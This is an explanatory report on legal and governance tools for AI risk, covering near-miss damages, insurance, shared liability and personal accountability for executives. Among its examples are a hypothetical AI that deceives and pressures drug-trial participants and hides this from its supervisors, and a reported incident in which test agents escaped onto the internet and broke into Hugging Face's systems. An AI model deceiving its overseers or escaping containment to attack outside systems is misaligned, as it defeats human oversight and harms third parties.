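Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts can already award punitive damages on top of compensation, and he would have them do so when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more.

In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a drug trial. The system can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm. At the trial, the jury also decides that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The damages then follow in three steps:

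- Compensation is 100 × $100,000, or $10 million.
- The average cost of the catastrophe is 0.2% of $1 trillion, or $2 billion.
- The company pays that $2 billion as punitive damages, which gives each victim an extra $20 million.

To make a company careful in advance, the damages may have to be much larger, because most risky decisions don't lead to a near miss. Suppose a company knows that using a system carries the same 0.2% chance of catastrophe and a 5% chance of a near miss. If the damages for a near miss are $2 billion, it would pay $100 million on average, a twentieth of the risk it imposes on others. A court would have to award $40 billion to make the company face the whole risk. If the chance of a near miss were only 0.1%, the award would have to be $2 trillion, which the company couldn't pay either.

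Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if warning shots are rare. The proposal could also make them rarer without making anyone safer. A company might train its models not to cheat in small ways that lead to lawsuits, without fixing whatever would make them dangerous later. To limit this, he would allow the extra damages only where the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

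Existing law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. He thinks state courts could relax the malice or recklessness requirement, but that legislation is more likely to succeed.

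A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that a regulator has to make a similar estimate, at least implicitly, when it decides how strict to be, and must do so before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury will at least know how one system failed. That is a fair point about who has better information, but a small error in the jury's estimate could change the damages greatly. If the jury put the probability at 1% instead of 0.2%, the damages would rise from $2 billion to $10 billion.

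### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover it, or raise enough capital to cover itself, couldn't release the model. A risky company would have to pay premiums before it harmed anyone, and an overconfident founder would have to convince a more cautious outsider.

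Texas's rule for oil and gas drillers suggests that compulsory insurance can make companies more careful. But the Texas insurers knew a good deal about wells and could look up each driller's safety record. AI insurers have no comparable record of catastrophes to learn from. If they can't tell careful developers from careless ones, Shavell's model suggests that compulsory insurance could weaken the incentive to be careful.

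In 2026 many insurers were trying to avoid AI risk. In January Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. In July *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risks. By November such exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, so a business may learn whether it has cover only when it makes a claim.

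These reports mostly concern ordinary businesses that use AI, but the problem is harder for frontier developers. Sellers reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that a catastrophic incident could exceed the insurance market's capacity.

A legislature that required full insurance against catastrophes might therefore effectively ban frontier models. People who think the models are too dangerous might welcome that. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) sees the lack of insurance as a problem for the economy and wants the government to help build an insurance market.

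A legislature could instead require an amount of coverage that insurers are willing to sell, such as $10 billion. An insurer would then care about the chance of a disaster, but not about whether it cost $10 billion or $10 trillion. The requirement would still be useful if the same precautions prevent disasters of both sizes.

### Sharing the bill

Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that if an AI company caused a disaster and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest in proportion to how risky each one was. Suppose a company with $100 billion causes $500 billion of damage, and four others have risk scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10. Those four would split the remaining $400 billion, owing $160 billion, $120 billion, $80 billion and $40 billion respectively.

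Friedman hopes this would make the race between companies less intense. Each would have a reason to watch its rivals, share safety tools with them and agree on common standards. The companies might also set up a joint insurance fund, as many of the largest American law firms have done, and charge safer members less.

Sharing liability could create moral hazard, since a company might be less careful if others would help pay for the harm it caused. Friedman's main safeguard is that the other companies would pay only after the responsible company had used up everything it had, so that company would have as much to lose as it does today.

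Friedman models the scheme on the guaranty funds of American states, through which healthy insurers pay the claims of insolvent ones. Lee, Mayers and Smith (1997), in *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking*, found that shareholder-owned insurers took more investment risk after states created these funds. Customers may have stopped worrying about whether their insurer was sound, and the funds generally charged members by size rather than by risk. Friedman suggests estimating an AI company's risk from its computing, the size of its models and its AI revenue, but these also mostly measure size, so a company that spent more on safety might owe just as much as before. The scheme would need a reliable measure of how carefully each company works, which nobody has.

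Weil estimates that making several AI companies jointly liable would raise the largest harm they could pay for by less than ten times. The increase might be even smaller, since a disaster caused by one company would probably make the others' share prices collapse.

### The nuclear bargain

American nuclear operators share liability under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country owes up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors. The insurance and these payments together provide about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do for the victims. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at about ten times the $16 billion available under the Act.

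*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the cap on nuclear liability gives victims quick compensation but doesn't limit the danger. It still suggests that offering AI companies a similar cap could persuade them to accept strict safety standards. Weil thinks this would be a mistake. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe even when its operator's liability is capped. Nobody can yet write such rules for AI, so he wants developers to remain liable for the worst disasters.

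The nuclear industry also offers a partial test of Friedman's hope that companies will watch one another. In 1979 American operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. They had shared liability since 1975, though for much smaller sums, but they acted only after the accident at Three Mile Island, when they also feared tougher regulation and forced closures. Shared liability may help, but it apparently wasn't enough to make them start monitoring one another.

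### When there is no court left

If AI killed everyone, or took control of the courts, nobody could collect damages. Strict liability, Friedman's pool and the nuclear model all depend on someone paying afterwards, so they give a company no direct reason to prevent such a disaster. Insurance premiums and near-miss damages could still influence the company, because it would pay them before any disaster. But an insurer has no financial reason to charge for the risk of extinction, since it would never receive a claim. That leaves near-miss damages, which the company would pay only if a near miss happened first.

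People can also sue before any harm occurs. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other American nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings about the technology. The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court had ruled on it by mid-November.

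The groups want a court order, not damages, so it doesn't matter whether the companies could pay for a catastrophe. But California law requires the groups to show that they have lost money or property themselves, and a judge may hesitate to halt a whole industry when Congress has chosen not to. If the groups won, the judge would in effect be regulating the industry without a regulator's staff or expertise.

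### Choosing not to know

Ramakrishnan's main argument against relying on liability is that it can discourage companies from investigating dangers. A company that tests a model and finds a problem has more evidence to hand over to anyone who later sues it than if it had never looked. That evidence may help prove that the model caused the harm, and may justify punitive damages by showing that the company knew about the risk.

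The same incentive could affect how companies release their models. If customers use a model through the developer's servers, the developer's logs may show that a criminal used it in a cyberattack. If the developer publishes the weights, the victims may never find out which model the criminal used. Publishing is often more dangerous because the developer can't withdraw the model, but it may also make it harder for victims to win a lawsuit.

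This matters more for AI than for most products because AI companies employ many of the people who understand the risks best. Near-miss damages would do the opposite of American aviation's confidential reporting system by attaching the largest penalties to the incidents other companies most need to hear about.

Ramakrishnan also worries about what a company would do after a disaster. A case can take years to reach judgment, and in that time a developer that expects to go bankrupt might gamble on saving itself, as some failing banks have done, by racing to build a more powerful model.

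One reply is that a jury can treat a failure to test as negligence in itself, and a company that has tested can use this in its defence, as OpenAI is doing in the Raine case. Lawsuits also uncover information. Much of what the public has heard about OpenAI's shortened tests comes from plaintiffs with a strong motive to investigate. Under strict liability, a company also gains less from ignorance, because it has to pay whether or not it knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan answers that knowing of the danger would still increase punitive damages, and that evidence about what caused the harm would become even more valuable to plaintiffs once they no longer had to prove carelessness.

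Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could also punish ignorance directly, by imposing extra damages on a company that harmed someone and had failed to look for the problem or to hire independent investigators. He doubts this would be enough. In 2024 he argued that tort law, the law of civil claims for injury, was the best way to govern AI. He now thinks highly dangerous capabilities are emerging, and that companies should be legally required to investigate the risks, with independent inspectors checking their work before anyone is hurt.

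Weil prefers to leave more to liability because regulators know less about frontier models than the companies do, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. Companies that follow the rules may also stop looking for better precautions. He would use regulation for risks that liability can't address, such as one company's release pushing a rival to be less careful.

Regulation and liability can also support each other. American courts don't have to accept an industry's usual practices as reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case over cargo lost on barges in a storm. The tugboats towing the barges had no working radio receivers, so they missed the storm warnings. Few tugs carried radios, but the court still found the tugs' owner at fault because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. A court could similarly use a published AI safety standard, even a voluntary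 one, to decide what a careful developer would have done. If the standard required thorough testing, a company would take a greater legal risk by staying ignorant of its system's dangers.

### Four conditions

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, set out four conditions that help to decide between the two approaches. They give different answers for different AI harms:

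| Condition | A chatbot gives dangerous advice | An AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The company: favours liability | The company knows its models, but governments know more about pathogens: mixed |
| Can the company pay for the harm? | Usually: favours liability | No: favours regulation |
| Will someone sue successfully? | Often, if the chat records survive: favours liability | Perhaps not, if nobody can trace the source: favours regulation |
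| Which costs less to run? | Liability, since most conversations harm nobody | Regulation is affordable, since there are few frontier developers |

The case for regulation is strongest for the largest disasters, but it depends on regulators being able to learn what the companies know. Requiring companies to test their models and report the results would help regulators learn this, even if the government set no other safety rules. Victims could also use the results as evidence in a lawsuit, which would give companies a reason to hide them, so the penalty for hiding results would have to be larger than what a company could save by doing it.

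Shavell concluded that society should often use both liability and regulation, because each works in some cases where the other fails. A company that has met every rule should still be liable if it knew of a danger that the regulator had missed. Otherwise the company would have no legal reason to address that danger.

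## Would personal accountability for AI executives work?

When an AI company pays damages, the executive who approved the release of a dangerous model may lose very little. Lawmakers could penalise executives directly, as British banking rules and American securities law already do. Such a rule is most likely to work if the person facing the penalty controls the risk, someone can detect a breach before a disaster, the penalty is likely and prompt, and people still feel free to report problems.

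### Penalties in the new AI laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on companies that train frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about those risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from the company for each violation, but nothing from its executives. If Anthropic paid the maximum for one violation, a co-founder with 1.4% of the shares and a fortune of about $20 billion would bear $14,000 of it.

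California legislators had considered a maximum penalty of $10 million before amendments reduced it, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An amendment to New York's RAISE Act also cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the lower figures into law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. Even the original maximum of $30 million for a repeat violation would have cost the same co-founder only $420,000.

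The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a large developer to give the state three contacts and, if it is privately held, to list everyone who owns 5% or more. The contacts only have to receive the state's questions and aren't made responsible for safety.

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. A company that provides a general-purpose model can owe up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. A fine of that size could end a chief executive's career, but the company would pay it.

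Some alarming incidents may fall outside the American state laws. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites a legal analysis which found that these laws arguably didn't require OpenAI to report the incident. In California, for example, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if the loss of control causes death or injury.

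### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on each model, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

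Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has since agreed to form its safety team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards should be in place a month later, and the companies aim to have held a board committee meeting by then. They have set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The executives put their reputations at some risk by signing it personally, but they face no fine or ban if their companies ignore it. They also disagree with the government about how much it achieves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

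### Lawsuits against directors

American law seldom holds executives personally liable for their company's violations. Fontenot, Broder and colleagues (2026) write in *Corporate Governance 2026* that officers and directors are normally liable only if they are directly involved in wrongdoing or completely neglect their duty to supervise.

Courts in Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated, make neglect hard to prove. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf if the board had no system for monitoring a major risk, or knowingly ignored the system it had. Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026), a law firm's guide, contrasts two cases. At the software company SolarWinds, two board committees discussed cybersecurity but didn't report back to the full board before a serious hack. The court dismissed the claim because having a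 flawed system was not bad faith. In 2025 it let a claim proceed against the directors of a drug company where violations of drug regulations had piled up for five years. The board had no committee overseeing compliance and no process for seeing the regulator's warning letters.

An AI company that carries out the White House accord will have a safety team, an auditor and a board committee. Going by the SolarWinds case, having these would protect its directors from most lawsuits over poor oversight, even if they worked badly. The accord could therefore reduce the directors' personal exposure.

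However, a working reporting system also puts warnings in front of directors, and ignoring a clear warning is harder to defend. California requires large developers to share employees' internal safety reports with officers and directors every quarter, but not with anyone a report accuses. Petrin (2026) makes a similar point about lawsuits in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, arguing that after a jury found that Meta and YouTube had deliberately designed addictive platforms, directors could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. According to Basu, *The New York Times* has reported that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In a lawsuit over that failure, much would depend on whether the warnings had reached the board.

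### Indemnities and insurance

Even a successful lawsuit may cost an executive nothing. Delaware lets a company promise its directors and officers an *indemnity*, which covers their legal costs and, in many cases, their settlements and fines, if they acted in good faith. A company's charter can also free directors, and to a lesser extent senior officers, from paying damages for mere carelessness.

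Directors' and officers' insurance, which the company usually buys, can cover executives' losses when the company is bankrupt or the law forbids it to pay. Policies typically exclude deliberate fraud, but most cases settle before a court decides whether there was any. If shareholders settle a claim for $40 million and the policy covers $50 million, the executive pays nothing.

*Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found 13 cases over about 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies, those who were not also executives, had paid damages or legal costs with their own money. Executives are closer to any wrongdoing and probably pay more often, but they have much the same protection.

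Companies have a good reason to cover their executives' personal liability. Capable people might refuse to run a company if one honest mistake could bankrupt them, and those who accepted might become too cautious. But a legislature that wants a financial penalty to affect executives has to stop anyone else from paying it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their employees or to insure employees against them.

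### Named managers in British banks

After the 2008 crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, makes both excuses harder to use. Regulators approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament had planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime started.

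One case closely resembles a rushed software release. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. Carlos Abarca, its chief information officer, was responsible for managing the supplier, another company in the same banking group. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined him £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the supplier was ready. Because the bank had already recorded his responsibilities, the regulator didn't have to work out who was in charge. But it didn't fine him until April 2023, five years after the failure.

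In 2018 regulators fined Barclays chief executive Jes Staley about £642,000 for trying to identify the writer of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a colleague. Personal accountability can therefore protect people who report problems, if executives are penalized for pursuing them.

Fines under the UK's Senior Managers Regime for financial firms have been rare. Parliament also made it a crime to recklessly cause a bank to fail, punishable by up to seven years in prison, but prosecutors have apparently never used it. The regime may still work because managers fear awkward conversations with regulators, which are much more common than fines.

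When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed said behaviour had improved, though banks have a reason to tell their regulator this. The rules also started for all banks at once, so researchers lack a good comparison group. In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden, partly by loosening the rules for less senior staff, but kept the principle that named individuals are responsible.

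An AI company could similarly name one person who decides whether a model is safe enough to release and another who protects its weights from theft. Each would need the authority to stop a release. Otherwise, they could be blamed for releases they had no power to prevent. British bank supervision would be harder to copy, because supervisors there examine firms continually, while California and New York mostly rely on AI companies to send in documents.

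### Signing for safety

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and finance chief of each listed American company to certify its financial reports. Anyone who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they acted wilfully. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its leaders have to certify its financial reports, but no American law makes them sign a comparable statement about the safety of its models.

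Requiring executives to certify their accounts seems to have had less effect than you would expect from the penalties. In the summer of 2002, regulators ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that share prices hardly reacted, whether or not companies certified on time. This may be because investors already knew which companies' accounts to trust.

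*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies increasingly used accounting estimates to flatter their profits until the Act passed in 2002, and did so less afterwards. But they turned increasingly to real business decisions that flattered profits, such as cutting useful spending. These decisions are harder for auditors to challenge and may harm the company more. The study can't show how much of the change came from the signatures, because the Act also strengthened audits and internal controls, and several huge frauds had just come to light.

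Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company whose fraud totaled about $2.7 billion, was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley's certification rules. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A law that punishes executives only for statements they know are false gives them a reason to avoid learning about problems. Sarbanes-Oxley partly deals with this by also making them certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention.

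A safety statement for AI could work similarly. An executive could certify which tests the company ran, which serious failures it knows about, and whether any safety staff objected to the release. An auditor could check each of these against the company's records before anyone was hurt. The executive shouldn't have to certify that the model is safe, because nobody can measure safety as accountants measure cash. California already forbids developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and requiring a signature would extend that duty to an individual executive.

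SolarWinds also shows how such a rule could go wrong. American securities regulators sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for allegedly exaggerating its security in a public statement. According to Frantz Ward, this was their first case against an individual security chief, and their evidence included internal presentations in which Brown had openly described the problems. They dropped the case in November 2025. If they had won, security chiefs elsewhere might have made fewer false public statements but also been less open about problems in internal presentations.

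### Pay that executives can lose

A company could also hold back part of an executive's pay and cancel it if a serious problem emerges. It can do this without a criminal trial and without having to recover money the executive has already spent. Long delays weaken the threat, though, much as delayed pay weakened the Indian loan officers' incentives.

Suppose a company holds back $1 million from an executive who has concealed a fault. The fault has a 10% chance of coming to light each year, and the executive discounts future money by 15% a year. The expected loss is the chance of discovery multiplied by what the held-back money is worth to the executive today:

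| Years held back | Chance of discovery in time | Value today of $1 million | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $870,000 | $87,000 |
| 4 | 34% | $572,000 | $197,000 |
| 7 | 52% | $376,000 | $196,000 |
| 10 | 65% | $247,000 | $161,000 |

Lengthening the delay from one year to four more than doubles the deterrent. A further increase to seven years catches more faults but deters this executive no better. The best delay would be longer if the executive were more patient or the fault took longer to surface. British regulators used to make the most senior bankers wait at least seven years for some of their bonus, but cut the required wait to four years in 2025.

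American companies can also reclaim pay after the executive has received it. Since late 2023, stock exchange rules have required listed companies to recover bonuses based on incorrect accounts, even if the executive did nothing wrong. The rules also bar the company from compensating the executive for the loss. They cover only accounting errors, so a dangerous model would not trigger them.

The evidence on reclaimed pay resembles the evidence on signed accounts. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions*, studied companies that chose to adopt rules for reclaiming executives' pay. These companies inflated their reported profits less through accounting estimates but more through business decisions, such as cutting research. Similarly, an AI company that cancelled bonuses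 for every reported incident could end up with fewer reports but just as many incidents. It would do better to cancel bonuses for hiding an incident.

Held-back pay would also affect hired managers much more than founders. A $1 million bonus means little to someone with $20 billion in shares. A rule for founders would have to restrict their shares for years, and those shares would still gain value if a gamble succeeded. A fixed sum of money wouldn't, but it would have to be enormous for a founder to care about it.

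### Criminal liability

Slabe, a lawyer and former policy adviser in Australia, proposes a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. Prosecutors would have to prove that the system caused harm above a set threshold, and that the company had developed it and deployed it, even if only internally. The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. He modelled this on a British law under which a large organisation commits a crime if it fails to prevent certain frauds by people acting for it.

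The design avoids a difficulty with existing criminal law, which generally requires a human being with a guilty mind. About 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, doing things that would have been crimes if a person had done them. But nobody had told the agents to do this, and an AI can't be a defendant.

Under Slabe's proposal, prosecutors would charge the company with a crime. He argues that a conviction also hurts its officers' careers and reputations, and that a court could order the company to withdraw a model or accept supervision. But convicting the company would affect an executive much less directly than a personal charge. His test of reasonable precautions could also encourage the defensive paperwork that some Korean workers complained about, although a good prosecutor could ask whether anyone had acted on it.

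American law has a precedent for going further. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so, not that he had taken part in it. An officer who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence. This standard is close to the control test and lets prosecutors act before anyone falls ill. Park was fined just $250, but two executives of a large egg producer each received three months in prison under the same doctrine after a 2010 salmonella outbreak linked to the company.

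Congress could apply this doctrine to AI, but compliance would be harder to judge. Food inspectors know what a clean warehouse looks like, whereas experts still disagree about how to make a frontier model safe. A legislature could start with duties that are easier to check, such as running the tests a company has promised to run, or keeping agents in a test environment without internet access.

Bills in Congress mostly take approaches other than personal accountability. Slabe says the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in 2026, would require transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits. He mentions no penalties for individuals. The AI Kill Switch Act, as Frantz Ward describes it, would address the danger directly by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or restrict an out-of-control model.

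### Harm without a culprit

Petrin, a professor of corporate governance, expects managers' personal fault to matter less as AI improves. Courts traditionally hold a company responsible by finding a person in it who did wrong. But an AI system can cause harm that nobody intended or foresaw, after hundreds of people have each made a small contribution. If a court has to find one guilty person, it may find none, and the company then avoids liability too. Petrin would rather courts ask whether the organisation as a whole met an objective standard of care. He also thinks AI may eventually become so capable that insisting on a human making the final decision is unwise.

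This is a strong argument against making a company's liability depend on an individual's guilt, but a weaker one against holding individuals responsible too. Petrin himself writes that people can usually trace harm from AI to a failure in design, training, testing or supervision. An executive may not understand why a model behaves as it does, but still knows whether the company shortened its tests.

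He also leaves managers a role as stewards who make sure that the company has suitable systems and controls. Courts could judge them on that if personal liability survived at all. The British regime already judges bankers in a similar way, by whether they took reasonable steps. Regulators fined Abarca without having to show that he understood each fault in TSB's software.

### Comparing the designs

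None of these designs passes all four tests easily:

| Design | Does the person control the risk? | Can others detect a breach before disaster? | Is the penalty likely and prompt? | Can people report problems freely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named managers | Yes, if they can stop a release | Yes, with regular inspections | Fines are rare and slow | Fairly, if punishing a whistleblower is a breach |
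| Signed safety statements | Yes, over what they sign | Yes, by checking company records | Possibly, with routine audits | Only if candid records are safe to write |
| Held-back pay | Depends on the person's job | Yes, if hiding a fault is a breach | Fairly likely, but slow | Not if reported incidents cost money |
| Slabe's company crime | Executives do so only through the company | No, because harm must come first | Unlikely and slow | Poorly, since reports may become evidence |
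| Personal crime, as in *Park* | Yes, or they have a defence | Yes, for rules that inspectors can check | Unlikely and slow | Poorly, since reporting may mean confessing |

Named managers and signed statements work best, mainly because they can apply to specific duties that someone can check in advance. They also work well together. A company could name the person who approves a release and have them sign the statement about its tests. Both still depend on a regulator or auditor checking the records often enough to make a false statement risky.

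Criminal penalties discourage reporting the most and are the hardest to insure against, so a legislature may want to reserve them for deliberate concealment. American aviation regulators make a similar distinction by waiving penalties for many honest mistakes that pilots report promptly. Protection for people who report problems with AI is patchy. California's new rules bar retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but legislators removed contractors from the bill. New York's amended Act has no such protection of its own.

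Anthropic's response to the Hugging Face attack shows why it matters what executives are punished for. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests and found three earlier intrusions that nobody had noticed. The threat of prison for any intrusion would have given its executives a strong reason not to search, while a penalty for failing to search or for hiding what they found would have given them a reason to search sooner.
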